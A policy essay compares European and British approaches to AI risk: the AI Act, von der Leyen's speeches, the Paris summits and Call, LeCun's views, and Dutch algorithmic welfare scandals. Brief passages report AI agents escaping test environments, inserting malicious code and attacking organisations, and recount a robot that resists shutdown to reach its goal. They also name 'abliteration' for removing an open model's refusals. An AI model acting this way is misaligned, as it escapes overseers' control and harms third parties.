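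When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it wanted to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and to stop member states from passing 27 different laws. It did not set out to regulate frontier risk. The bulk of the Act is therefore better evidence than Article 55 of why the EU first decided to legislate on AI, and it supports the continental half of the claimed split.

The number of companies is a weaker argument, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model and any rule aimed at such models will cover only those few. The British institute also focuses on a handful of developers. More than thirty models had passed the threshold by mid-2025. The EU acted late, but so did Britain, where ministers turned their attention to catastrophic risk only in the spring of 2023. Both changed course in the year after ChatGPT appeared. Britain did so faster and more publicly,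 while the EU put its change into law.

The length of a chapter is also a poor guide to when its rules apply. The AI Office has been able to enforce the systemic-risk rules since August 2026. Amendments that year postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. EU legislators had not decided that discrimination matters less than weapons, and the Act's outright bans, including the one on social scoring, have applied since February 2025. Even so, a company that trains a frontier model must already assess whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, while a company that sells software for ranking job applicants has until December 2027 to meet most of its duties under the Act. The same date applies to the fundamental rights assessment that some users of high-risk systems must complete before using them. In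 November 2026 the Commission was still seeking public comments on the form for that assessment.

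## Warnings of catastrophe from the EU's institutions

The specialists who enforce the EU's systemic-risk rules could worry about weapons and loss of control even if no senior politician did. Britain's reputation comes largely from a politician, Sunak, who spoke about extinction while prime minister. His nearest equivalent in the EU is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission since 2019. She can't pass laws, but the Commission proposes nearly all of the laws the EU passes.

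Von der Leyen warned about frontier AI in her 2023 and 2026 State of the Union addresses, the speeches on the year ahead that she gives to the European Parliament each September. A few members of the Parliament (MEPs) had warned about it before she did.

### The MEPs' letter of April 2023

On 17 April 2023 twelve MEPs working on the AI Act published an open letter. They included Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the Parliament's work on the law. The MEPs asked von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a world summit on "very powerful" AI to agree on first principles for developing, controlling and deploying it. They urged governments, including undemocratic ones, to show restraint in pursuing such systems. They also promised to write rules for foundation models into the AI Act.

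The MEPs were answering another open letter, published in March, in which the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, had asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The MEPs thought parts of the letter were alarmist, and they did not ask for a pause themselves. But they agreed with its main point, that AI was advancing fast enough to need serious attention from politicians.

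The British government had just published its white paper then, and Sunak announced his summit seven weeks later. So the MEPs writing the EU's supposedly rights-minded law were probably the first prominent European politicians to ask for a summit on the most powerful AI, ahead of British ministers.

Twelve MEPs are not the Parliament, though, and neither Biden nor von der Leyen called the summit they wanted. Sunak held one. The MEPs did keep their own promise, since the Parliament's draft of June 2023 contained the binding duties for foundation models that later became the systemic-risk tier. No other warning from an EU politician has had a law follow it so closely. (The signatories were already drafting that law, so their letter probably announced the rules more than it caused them.)

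### Extinction in the 2023 address

Von der Leyen (2023), *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, delivered on 13 September 2023, seven weeks before Bletchley, introduced AI through a discussion of rights. She said that disinformation, harmful content and threats to privacy had led to a breach of people's fundamental rights, and that Europe had responded by becoming the "global pioneer of citizen's rights in the digital world". Her examples were the Digital Services Act, which deals with illegal and harmful content online, and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms. She then said the same should be true of AI.

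She named some benefits of AI, such as better healthcare, and then turned to what she called its very real threats. She read out the whole extinction statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, had published in May. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

Von der Leyen didn't explain how AI might cause extinction, and she mentioned neither biological weapons nor loss of control. She said only that the technology had military as well as civilian uses, that it was moving faster than its developers had expected, and that time to guide it responsibly was running short.

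Her proposals came under three headings:

- *Guardrails.* The EU should adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. Von der Leyen's "number one priority" was that AI should develop in a human-centric, transparent and responsible way.
- *Governance.* The world should have a body for AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. Scientists, companies and independent experts would advise on AI's risks and benefits for humanity.
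- *Innovation.* The EU would let AI start-ups train their models on its public supercomputers. Companies would also promise to follow the principles of the AI Act before it took effect.

Of these proposals, only the scientific panel, and perhaps her closing call for minimum global standards, addressed a danger on the scale she had warned of. The AI Act, as her Commission had drafted it, contained no rules for the most capable models, and giving start-ups more computing power, whatever its merits, would do little to prevent extinction.

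Von der Leyen moved from digital rights to extinction within a few sentences, and treated the EU's record on the first as a reason to trust it with the second. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Brussels and London have different fears about AI. Six weeks later, Sunak quoted the same statement about extinction at the Royal Society and also proposed an international panel of experts inspired by the IPCC.

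People remember Sunak's speech and not von der Leyen's partly because he devoted a whole speech to AI, said which weapons and crimes worried him, and had a summit and a new institute to go with it. Von der Leyen gave AI a few minutes in an address that also covered wind power, Chinese electric cars, migration and the war in Ukraine. Her 2023 address is weak evidence that catastrophe is the harm she would have raised if she had time for only one, though it is good evidence that fear of catastrophe was respectable in Brussels.

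Some of what von der Leyen proposed happened. The EU changed the rules for its supercomputers in 2024 to admit AI start-ups. That September more than a hundred companies signed the AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges to prepare for the AI Act through steps such as listing high-risk systems and training staff. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which is close to what she had described. She can't claim much of the credit for it, because the UN's advisers had recommended such a panel and the countries at Bletchley had already commissioned Bengio's report.

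### A more specific warning in 2026

By September 2025 her message on AI had shifted to industry. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, quotes her as telling the Parliament that year that "a European AI is crucial for our independence".

Von der Leyen changed course on 16 September 2026. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*, report that she no longer thought Europe had to develop the frontier technology itself to get the most value from it. She also described the danger in far more detail than in 2023. She said hackers could use AI for attacks on a scale that people had once thought impossible, and she saw a growing danger in models that improve themselves. She pointed to agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) that had escaped from their test environments and inserted malicious code. She said the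 heads of the most advanced companies were telling the Commission it was time to slow down on self-improving models, and added, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

Her remedy was to help them. According to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026), she promised to invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how the EU could "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". To pace the frontier means to control how fast the most capable models advance. She called the AI Act a crucial part of the guardrails, and said that the EU would work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluating models, verification, early warning and AI security. (Verification here would mean ways to check that a developer or a country is keeping its word.)

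Von der Leyen took her 2023 warning from a statement signed by company heads and scientists, and much of her 2026 warning also came from company heads. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained to Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen had copied the rhetoric of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, almost wholesale. This is a fair criticism of her independence, but it is weaker evidence against the warning itself, since by then OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed attacks by their own models.

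Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute had the opposite worry. He found von der Leyen unusually direct about the risks but thought Brussels had yet to set firm limits, have outsiders test the strongest models, or explain convincingly how Europe would respond if nobody could show that people still had real control over a system. Uuk has identified the main gap, because von der Leyen described a danger that might require stopping something, then offered to support what the companies were already doing about it.

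### "We want AI"

Journalists reported the speech's message differently. One headline was *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026). The German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org used a different line from the speech as its headline, *„Wir wollen Künstliche Intelligenz“* ("We want artificial intelligence") (Rudl, 2026).

Tomas Rudl reads von der Leyen as wanting AI to spread through the whole of society. She spoke of taking it off screens and into factories, hospitals, farms, energy grids, cars and defence. He also reports her warnings and her statement that the EU wants, above all, AI that stays under human control. But he notes that some people find it strange to hear apocalyptic warnings from the companies that sell the products, and that such forecasts are hard to distinguish from publicity. On this view, democratic societies have to restrain the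 companies as well as the technology, whereas von der Leyen was offering the companies a seat at the table.

Plenty of evidence supports Rudl. In the printed text of her *State of the Union 2026 Address* (2026), von der Leyen calls kickstarting Europe's economy "our number one priority". Three weeks earlier she had told France's largest employers' federation that AI was "an economic and technological battle" and a powerful lever for productivity, The National (2026) reported. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the leaflet of pledges that accompanied the address, puts AI under the heading "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence". Two of its three AI pledges, the meeting with the laboratories and the work with partner countries, are about safety. The third is a promise of "game changing initiatives" for AI in five sectors, including health, transport and defence.

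The leaflet also quotes her argument for linking the two aims, that Europe will never unlock AI's possibilities without addressing its risks. A sceptic could say that this makes safety a means to growth. That seems about right, but it would be true of many British speeches too. Someone can want hospitals to use AI and also fear a model that improves itself.

Even if Rudl is right that von der Leyen's real subject was adoption, that would do little to support the claimed split. It would mean that the EU's most senior official was putting growth ahead of fundamental rights in 2026. None of her three AI pledges concerned rights, although she announced a separate law on jobs and another to protect children online.

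### The invitation to the laboratories

No news outlet seems to have reported on the promised meeting by early December 2026. The meeting may have happened in private, or the Commission may still be arranging it.

Von der Leyen had already met some of the likely guests that summer. On 17 June, G7 leaders held a working lunch at Evian in France on the safe, rapid and effective deployment of AI. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were due to attend. But her concern at Evian, three months before she made the promise, was almost the reverse. The American government had just barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic had responded by suspending them for every customer. Von der Leyen argued that it was in both sides' interest for people and companies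 to be able to use the best models safely, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*.

In June she asked for access to American models, and in September she asked for help to slow the development of their successors. Together the requests show how weak her position is, though they don't contradict each other. The Commission can restrict a model on the EU market, but it has no direct control over how fast a company in California trains the next one. If that company withdrew from Europe, European businesses would suffer first.

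In the same address, von der Leyen responded much more firmly to a different harm. She announced an EU Kids Act, which would ban social media for children under 13 and make platforms prove that they are safe for children. The Commission adopted the proposal the next day. Her response to the danger from self-improving models was a discussion with the companies about their own efforts. The frontier laboratories were already subject to the AI Act, and the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information three weeks earlier. Still, the remedies suggest that she treated protecting children as the more urgent of the two.

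### November 2026: the Parliament and the leaders

In April 2023 twelve MEPs asked for a summit to settle some initial principles. The Parliament went further on 12 November 2026, when it adopted a resolution that combined the protection of fundamental rights with a call for an international agreement on AI. More than half of its 720 members voted for the resolution, which passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions.

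A resolution of this kind is not binding. Under the EU treaties, the member governments, meeting in the Council, authorise the Commission to negotiate an international agreement, and the Parliament normally votes only on the result. MEPs also tend to build such texts by compromise, with each political group adding the subjects it cares about. The resolution therefore shows that a large majority could vote for both concerns at once, not that most MEPs care equally about each. Even so, nobody would predict such a vote from the usual picture of a Parliament that talks about rights instead of catastrophe.

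The next day the 27 heads of state or government met in Dublin for their first in-depth discussion of AI. António Costa, who chairs their meetings as president of the European Council, had named three aims: competitiveness, less dependence on foreign technology and international cooperation on governing AI (The Brussels Times, *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*, described the agenda as "competitiveness first". The leaders were due to hear briefings from Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the best-known scientists to warn that AI could escape human control.

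The results leaned towards Mensch's side of the briefing. B.T.'s *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem i* (2026), a Danish report, says that von der Leyen arrived with the message that Europe should use its manufacturers' data to create growth. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that the leaders called for more investment and closer cooperation to make Europe competitive in AI. Costa did stress supervision and international cooperation. He said the leaders would return to the subject in February 2027, and that AI's effect on society would be a central theme of a social summit later that year. Xinhua reports no decision on frontier risk and no reply to the agreement the Parliament had voted for a day earlier.

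In the EU, the leaders of the member states have the authority most like a British prime minister's. They listened to warnings in Dublin, or at least arranged to, and then talked mostly about money for industry. This is the best evidence in the EU's recent record for the view that worry about catastrophe has less influence on leaders there than it had in London in 2023, though it is not evidence that concern for rights has more.

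### Testing models together

Von der Leyen's promise to evaluate models with Britain and Canada built on existing cooperation, because the EU and both countries already belonged to an international network of public bodies that test AI. Governments agreed to create the network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The AI Office represents the EU, and France has its own seat. In December 2025 the members changed the network's name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain now chairs it.

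The network exists because two competent laboratories can test the same model and get different results. If one gives the model ten attempts at breaking into a practice computer system and the other gives it only one, the first may report that the model is dangerous and the second that it is harmless. Results also change with the wording of the task, the tools the model may use and the language of the test. The members therefore run joint exercises in which several teams test the same models on agreed tasks, compare the results and work out which differences come from the model and which from the method.

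Their subjects extend beyond frontier risk. The first exercise, in 2024, tested one of Meta's Llama models on general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. A later one, published in July 2025, examined agents. Singapore led the part on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and Britain's AISI led the part on cyberattacks. At its launch the network also made synthetic content a priority, which includes faked sexual images of real people.

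The network matters to the claimed split mainly because British and EU officials sit in the same meetings and help write the same tests. They began doing so nearly two years before von der Leyen promised to cooperate. This supports the view that testing bodies resemble each other wherever they are. But the network has no power over companies or its own members, and it also includes Kenya and Japan, so a common test is better evidence of what AI testers have in common as a profession than of any agreement particular to Europe.

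### Budgets and laws

The big sums in EU policy on AI go to computing. The Commission's InvestAI programme, launched in February 2025, promised to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large data centres called gigafactories. By the Dublin meeting, von der Leyen was speaking of seven gigafactories and around €30 billion. She also estimated that Europe would need at least €500 billion for its wider technology ambitions. The gigafactory money is uncertain because, Stanciuc reports, the project is held up by a dispute between member states over the EU budget for 2028 to 2034.

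Spending on safety is far smaller. In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess the dangers of general-purpose models. Separate lots covered weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation and broader effects on society. The gigafactories are supposed to attract €30 billion, more than three thousand times as much, but that ratio exaggerates the gap because much of the money would be private investment in buildings and chips, and the contracts are only part of what the AI Office spends on safety. Still, neither of von der Leyen's addresses came with a sum for safety comparable to the £100 million Britain gave its institute.

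The warnings have affected the law less than their language might suggest. The systemic-risk tier came from the Parliament and was first drafted three months before von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement. In 2026 she announced no new law on frontier models, and the AI Office had started to enforce the existing one before she spoke.

In 2026, EU legislators postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but let its duties for frontier models take effect on time. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Commission had, as he put it, teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate.

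## France and Germany: sceptics, safety campaigners and official positions

The EU's leaders talked mostly about industry in Dublin, as France and Germany had done since at least 2023, when both resisted binding rules for foundation models. But neither country has a single view of AI risk. In France, a world-famous scientist thinks fear of extinction is nonsense, campaigners want governments to forbid the most dangerous systems, and a state institute evaluates models. President Emmanuel Macron has also hosted two international meetings on AI, in 2025 and 2026, with nearly opposite messages.

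### LeCun's case against extinction fears

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Both later warned that AI could escape human control, but LeCun disagrees. In 2024, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI soon threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company, AMI Labs, in Paris.

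Part of his case is technical. A language model writes one token at a time, and LeCun argues that each token has some chance, *e*, of taking the answer off course. If these errors are independent and the model never recovers from one, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is:

(1 − e)^n

If each token had a 1% chance of error, a 500-token answer would be correct less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded that language models could not carry out long plans, and he often said that they understood the physical world less well than a cat.

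LeCun's arithmetic is right, but its assumptions are doubtful because models can notice and correct their mistakes. OpenAI's agents could hardly have broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face in 2026 if small errors ruined every long chain of steps. LeCun may still be right that a different design would work better, as his company is betting. But his reassurance depended on current systems being incapable of long plans, and that claim has become harder to defend.

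His other main argument, which doesn't depend on what current models can do, is that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that humans have that urge because they evolved as a social species, whereas a machine would have only the goals its designers gave it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to resist being switched off, even with no wish to dominate anybody, because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were off. LeCun answered that engineers would add an objective forbidding such behaviour, and would correct the machine if it misbehaved.

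So they disagree about whether engineers can reliably give AI the right objectives, and whether the first failures will be small enough to learn from. LeCun compares AI to the jet engine, which engineers made safe through decades of refinement, without settling every danger in advance. The comparison holds as long as people are still able to investigate an AI failure after it happens.

LeCun fears that a few American companies will control the assistants through which people get their information. In 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that would shut out openly available models. Meta released its models openly at the time, so the argument suited his employer. He fits neither side of the claimed split, because he worries about AI's effects on democracy and culture but concluded that research should be regulated less.

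### The AI commission and Macron's investments

French ministers heard this view directly. In September 2023 the government appointed a commission on AI under Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive, and the economist Philippe Aghion. Its members included LeCun, Arthur Mensch of Mistral, and Cédric O, a former digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral. The commission had no member of comparable standing who spoke for the people who had just persuaded Sunak to hold a summit.

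The commission delivered its report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France* ("AI: our ambition for France"), to Macron in March 2024. It made 25 recommendations and called for spending about €5 billion a year for five years on areas such as computing power, training and investment in companies. The members expected neither mass unemployment nor automatic growth. They wrote little about catastrophic risk, but proposed a world organisation to evaluate and oversee AI systems.

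The commission wanted to remove some of the prior authorisations that researchers need to use health records. A country that cared most about fundamental rights would probably not start there. The report is therefore good evidence that official France was not preoccupied with catastrophe in 2024, but it does little to show that rights were the main concern instead.

Macron's emphasis was much the same. In December 2023, days after negotiators agreed the AI Act, he complained that Europe was going to regulate things it no longer produced or invented. In February 2025 he announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI. France has plenty of nuclear electricity for data centres, and his pitch to investors was "plug, baby, plug" (Euronews, 2025), a play on Donald Trump's oil-drilling slogan.

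He has not dropped the subject since. On 2 December 2026 the French presidency announced EFAI, a public-private initiative for research in "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that Europe controls itself (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). In the same week eight European groups agreed in Paris to work together to "win the AI race" (Euronews, *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate*, 2026).

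### CeSIA and the call for red lines

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a non-profit founded in Paris in 2024, takes nearly the opposite view from LeCun's and has much in common with AI safety groups in London and Berkeley. It trains students and researchers in AI safety and tries to persuade French politicians that the risks from frontier AI are real.

CeSIA's most visible success was the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which it organised with The Future Society, a policy non-profit, and Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. They launched it on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. More than 70 organisations and 200 prominent people signed, including Bengio and several Nobel laureates, such as Hinton. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines, which would prohibit certain AI uses and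 behaviours, and to enforce them.

The organisers' suggestions included bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons, on systems that copy themselves without permission, and on systems that people can't shut down. They also included bans on mass surveillance, social scoring, and machines that pass themselves off as human. The EU's AI Act had already prohibited social scoring to protect people's rights. A French group best known for warning about loss of control listed social scoring alongside self-replication, and apparently saw no tension between the two.

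The organisers could do this because a red line is a ban, and its supporters need to agree only that each item is intolerable, not on which harm is worst. This helps build a coalition, but it postpones the harder question of where the money and inspectors should go first. With less than a month of 2026 left, governments had not reached the agreement that the signatories wanted.

### A state institute without its own budget

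France also has a public body for the work that CeSIA considers urgent. The government announced the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'IA (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit. Its remit includes analysing systemic risks to national security, supporting regulators who apply AI law, and evaluating the performance and reliability of models. The French word *sécurité* can mean either safety or security, so France avoided the choice between them that Britain made two weeks later when it renamed AISI.

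INESIA is a partnership of four existing organisations: the national cybersecurity agency, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory, and an office of data scientists who assist regulators. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's department for business steer it jointly. The government created no new legal entity and announced no separate budget.

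INESIA's remit is wider than AISI's, since it includes help with ordinary regulation, but it has far fewer resources. Britain gave its institute £100 million and let it recruit from the leading laboratories, while INESIA depends on what its four members can spare from their other work. The members have expertise, and the testing laboratory had evaluated AI systems for years before ChatGPT. Even so, the commitment is modest compared with the €109 billion for AI that the president announced.

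The choice of the defence secretariat fits a pattern of the French state treating frontier AI as a security matter. Macron made AI the only subject of the defence council on 14 October 2026, a meeting at which the president and ministers decide on national security. Loupia (2026) points out in *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace* that the National Assembly had still not debated a cybersecurity law in full session, nearly two years after the EU's deadline. French companies' security duties depended on that law.

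### The Paris summit of February 2025

The February 2025 meeting followed summits at Bletchley and in Seoul, but France renamed it the AI Action Summit and widened it to innovation and the economy. Bouverot, who had co-chaired the AI commission, ran it. She called existential risks "science fiction", according to *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, a sharply critical account in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Organisers moved discussion of Bengio's scientific report to a back room. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that companies and researchers who wanted to present work on security threats had to hire space in hotels.

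The final statement called for open, inclusive and ethical AI, and also covered access for poorer countries, the environment and the future of work. In the text that the Prime Minister of Canada published, signatories wanted AI to be "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries backed the statement, including France, India and China. Jessica Galissaire, a French policy researcher, told Euronews that texts with so many authors often end up very weak.

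The governments that signed the Paris statement dropped a promise they had made in Seoul in May 2024 to identify the thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would become severe. They had hoped to develop proposals before the Paris summit. Transformer's *Leaked*, which published the statement in advance, found that it built on none of the commitments from the earlier summits. France had signed at Bletchley, so its government was retreating from a position it had accepted 15 months earlier.

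Britain and the United States did not sign the declaration. The British government cited national security and "global governance" as its reasons (GNA's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* (2025)). A spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" (quoted in The Standard). The government told Reuters that it would only ever sign what was in Britain's national interest (Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill). It also said it agreed with much of the statement, and on the same day it signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

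Britain's refusal to sign the declaration on human rights and inclusion that France hosted, on the grounds that it neglected security, only partly supports the claimed split. Britain's stated reasons referred to national security, not extinction. The United States also refused, but its complaints were quite different. Its delegation had objected to references to existential risk, the environment and a role for the UN, according to *The Paris Summit*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, so it wanted even less about catastrophe in the declaration. Some critics suspected that Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, mainly wanted to stay close to Washington.

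At the Paris summit, investment rather than rights replaced catastrophic risk as the subject. RUSI, a London defence think tank, found discussion of current harms "notably muted" too.

Some British experts preferred the French approach to their own government's. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats and towards human rights, inclusion and work. They wrote the paper at Oxford, where Bostrom also made his case for worrying about superintelligence.

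### The Paris Call of November 2026

Macron sounded very different on 9 November 2026. He told about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, some of them on video, that AI already carried real risks to collective security. Many of them then signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They made commitments under three headings:

- *Evaluation.* Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will concentrate on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, and publish those findings that are not sensitive in a standard format.
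- *Responsibility.* Developers will disclose what their models can do and which risks they know of, and support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They will install ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that laws must make clear who answers for large-scale damage.
- *Warning.* Signatories will share information about serious incidents and try to classify them in the same way. Governments will give whistleblowers a confidential channel.

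The promise about shutdown could matter because it covers models that are still in testing. The attacks of summer 2026 began in tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Office has power over a model at that stage. The companies accepted a duty there, though only a voluntary one. They also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a way of altering an open model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. LeCun's old argument for open models gave that concern little weight.

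CeSIA said that the Call was too weak. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it contains no deadlines and no shared limits on risk. A shared limit might, for example, bar companies from releasing a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Without one, each company can test its model, publish the result and decide for itself that the danger is acceptable. The criticism is fair, particularly in Paris, where the thresholds promised in Seoul were due at the 2025 summit.

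Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

The Call doesn't mention human rights, discrimination or privacy, but the next day the French presidency published a charter on AI and children, drawn up by a coalition for children's rights and protection (Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026)). Like Sunak in 2023, Macron addressed frontier risk in one document and rights in another. Judged on content alone, the 2026 Call would probably seem more British than the Paris text on inclusion.

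### Whether Britain signed the Call

The published lists of signatories conflict. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Stanciuc also counts six. But the Dutch government's copy on Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

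Late signatures would explain most of this, since the Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements. The Canadians may also have published an earlier draft, because their copy does not include "verification" among the urgent tasks, while the Dutch copy and the French presidency's own (Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026)) do. But the Dutch list leaves out one company on the Canadian list, Sakana AI, so it isn't simply the same list with additions.

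The Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer, joined Macron's call, thanked him for his work on international cooperation and offered AISI's expertise. It does not mention a British signature. Britain probably did sign, after the first list had gone out, but the Dutch list is the only official evidence for it. Whether or not it signed, Burnham supported the aim, and this time nobody in London complained that the French had neglected security.

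### Germany

German scientists have warned about frontier AI in much the same terms as their British colleagues. Frank Hutter, a machine-learning professor in Freiburg, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Bengio and Hinton on managing extreme risks from AI. Daniel Privitera founded the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank on AI risk, and became a lead writer of Bengio's international report.

Both men's best-known work on the subject was international, and AISI in London provided the secretariat for Bengio's report. Marius Hobbhahn, a German researcher who studies whether models deceive their developers, also runs his organisation, Apollo Research, from London. Germany has people who worry about loss of control, but some of the most prominent are based in Britain or found a platform there.

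Germany's federal government has mostly talked about industry. Friedrich Merz's coalition, which took office in May 2025, promised to make Germany an "AI nation", and its technology strategy that July aimed to produce a tenth of economic output with AI by 2030. In November 2025 Merz and Macron held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, where both governments asked the EU to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by a year. The claimed split suggests that they would instead have defended these rules, which protect job applicants and borrowers, as central to a European model.

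In February 2026 the German cabinet approved a bill to make the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, the main supervisor of the AI Act, and promised to keep bureaucracy low. That summer Germany also signed a cooperation agreement with Britain, which DG Trésor (2026), a bulletin from the French Treasury, files under data and AI. But Germany was not a founding member of the international testing network, and it is on neither list of countries that signed the Paris Call. (Black Forest Labs, a company from Freiburg, did sign.)

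Concern for rights is strongest outside the federal government. In March 2023 the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, published an opinion on AI in medicine, schools, public debate and administration. It judged systems mainly by whether they widen or narrow people's ability to act for themselves. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decisions, has argued that warnings about extinction distract from harm people already suffer, and flatter AI companies by making their products seem all-powerful. The German site netzpolitik.org raised a similar doubt about von der Leyen's speech in 2026.

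The Ada Lovelace Institute and other British critics said much the same about Bletchley. AlgorithmWatch has more in common with these critics than with Merz's digital ministry, which supports the view that the disagreement is between kinds of institution.

### How much influence the warners have

In Britain, people who feared catastrophe persuaded the prime minister in 2023 and got a summit and an institute. Nobody in France or Germany has had comparable success. The French AI commission included LeCun and Mensch, an organiser of the 2025 summit thought existential risk was science fiction, and INESIA has no budget of its own. The split is real in this respect, but the people who got the French and German governments' attention instead were mostly advocates of growth, and only occasionally of rights.

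The gap has narrowed in France. Of the four civil-society signatories that the Canadian government lists for the Paris Call, three have close French ties: SaferAI, a Paris non-profit that rates companies' risk management; the research institute Ifri; and AI Safety Connect, whose representative, Nicolas Miailhe, also founded The Future Society. The Call's commitments on weapons, loss of control and independent evaluation are largely what such groups had been asking for. These groups are now present at the Élysée palace when French officials discuss frontier risk, which they were not in February 2025. There has been no comparable change in Germany, at least in public.

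British influence has limits too. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the British government intends to seek an international agreement during its 2027 G20 presidency before it introduces its own AI law. British campaigners still have no statute like the EU's, which applies in France, although their institute is well funded and the French one is poorly funded.

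Macron's change of tone also came after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked other organisations, so the incidents probably persuaded him more than the campaigners did. If so, French concern may fade once the incidents are out of the news. Three weeks after the Paris Call, the presidency published another "Paris call", for European leadership in technology and industry.

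## Dutch and Nordic interest in frontier risk

The Netherlands, Finland and Norway are three of the six countries on the Canadian government's list of Paris Call signatories. None of them has a company that trains frontier models, and before 2026 none was known for worrying about loss of control over AI. The Netherlands was better known in debates about AI and rights, where it is a standard warning because the Dutch state used automated systems against its own citizens on a large scale.

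### The Dutch scandals

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. Between about 2005 and 2019 it wrongly treated tens of thousands of them as fraudsters. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check. The model gave each application a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official then reviewed the highest-scoring applications without any explanation of why the model had picked them. The authority could demand back a whole year's allowance over a fault as small as a missing signature. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes or custody of their children.

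The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents had been wronged, but by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000. Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model was only part of the cause. Most of the harm came from the rule requiring full repayment, which officials and judges had based on a harsh reading of the law. But the model helped determine who faced that rule, and it made foreigners more likely to face it.

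Another system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), looked for fraud by neighbourhood. A municipality or agency that suspected benefit, tax or labour fraud in a district could ask the social affairs ministry for an analysis. The state then combined its various offices' records on the residents, which covered up to 17 categories of data, including work, fines, debts, housing and health insurance. Software compared these records with a secret risk model and flagged the addresses that fitted it. Officials could investigate those addresses, and nobody had to tell the residents.

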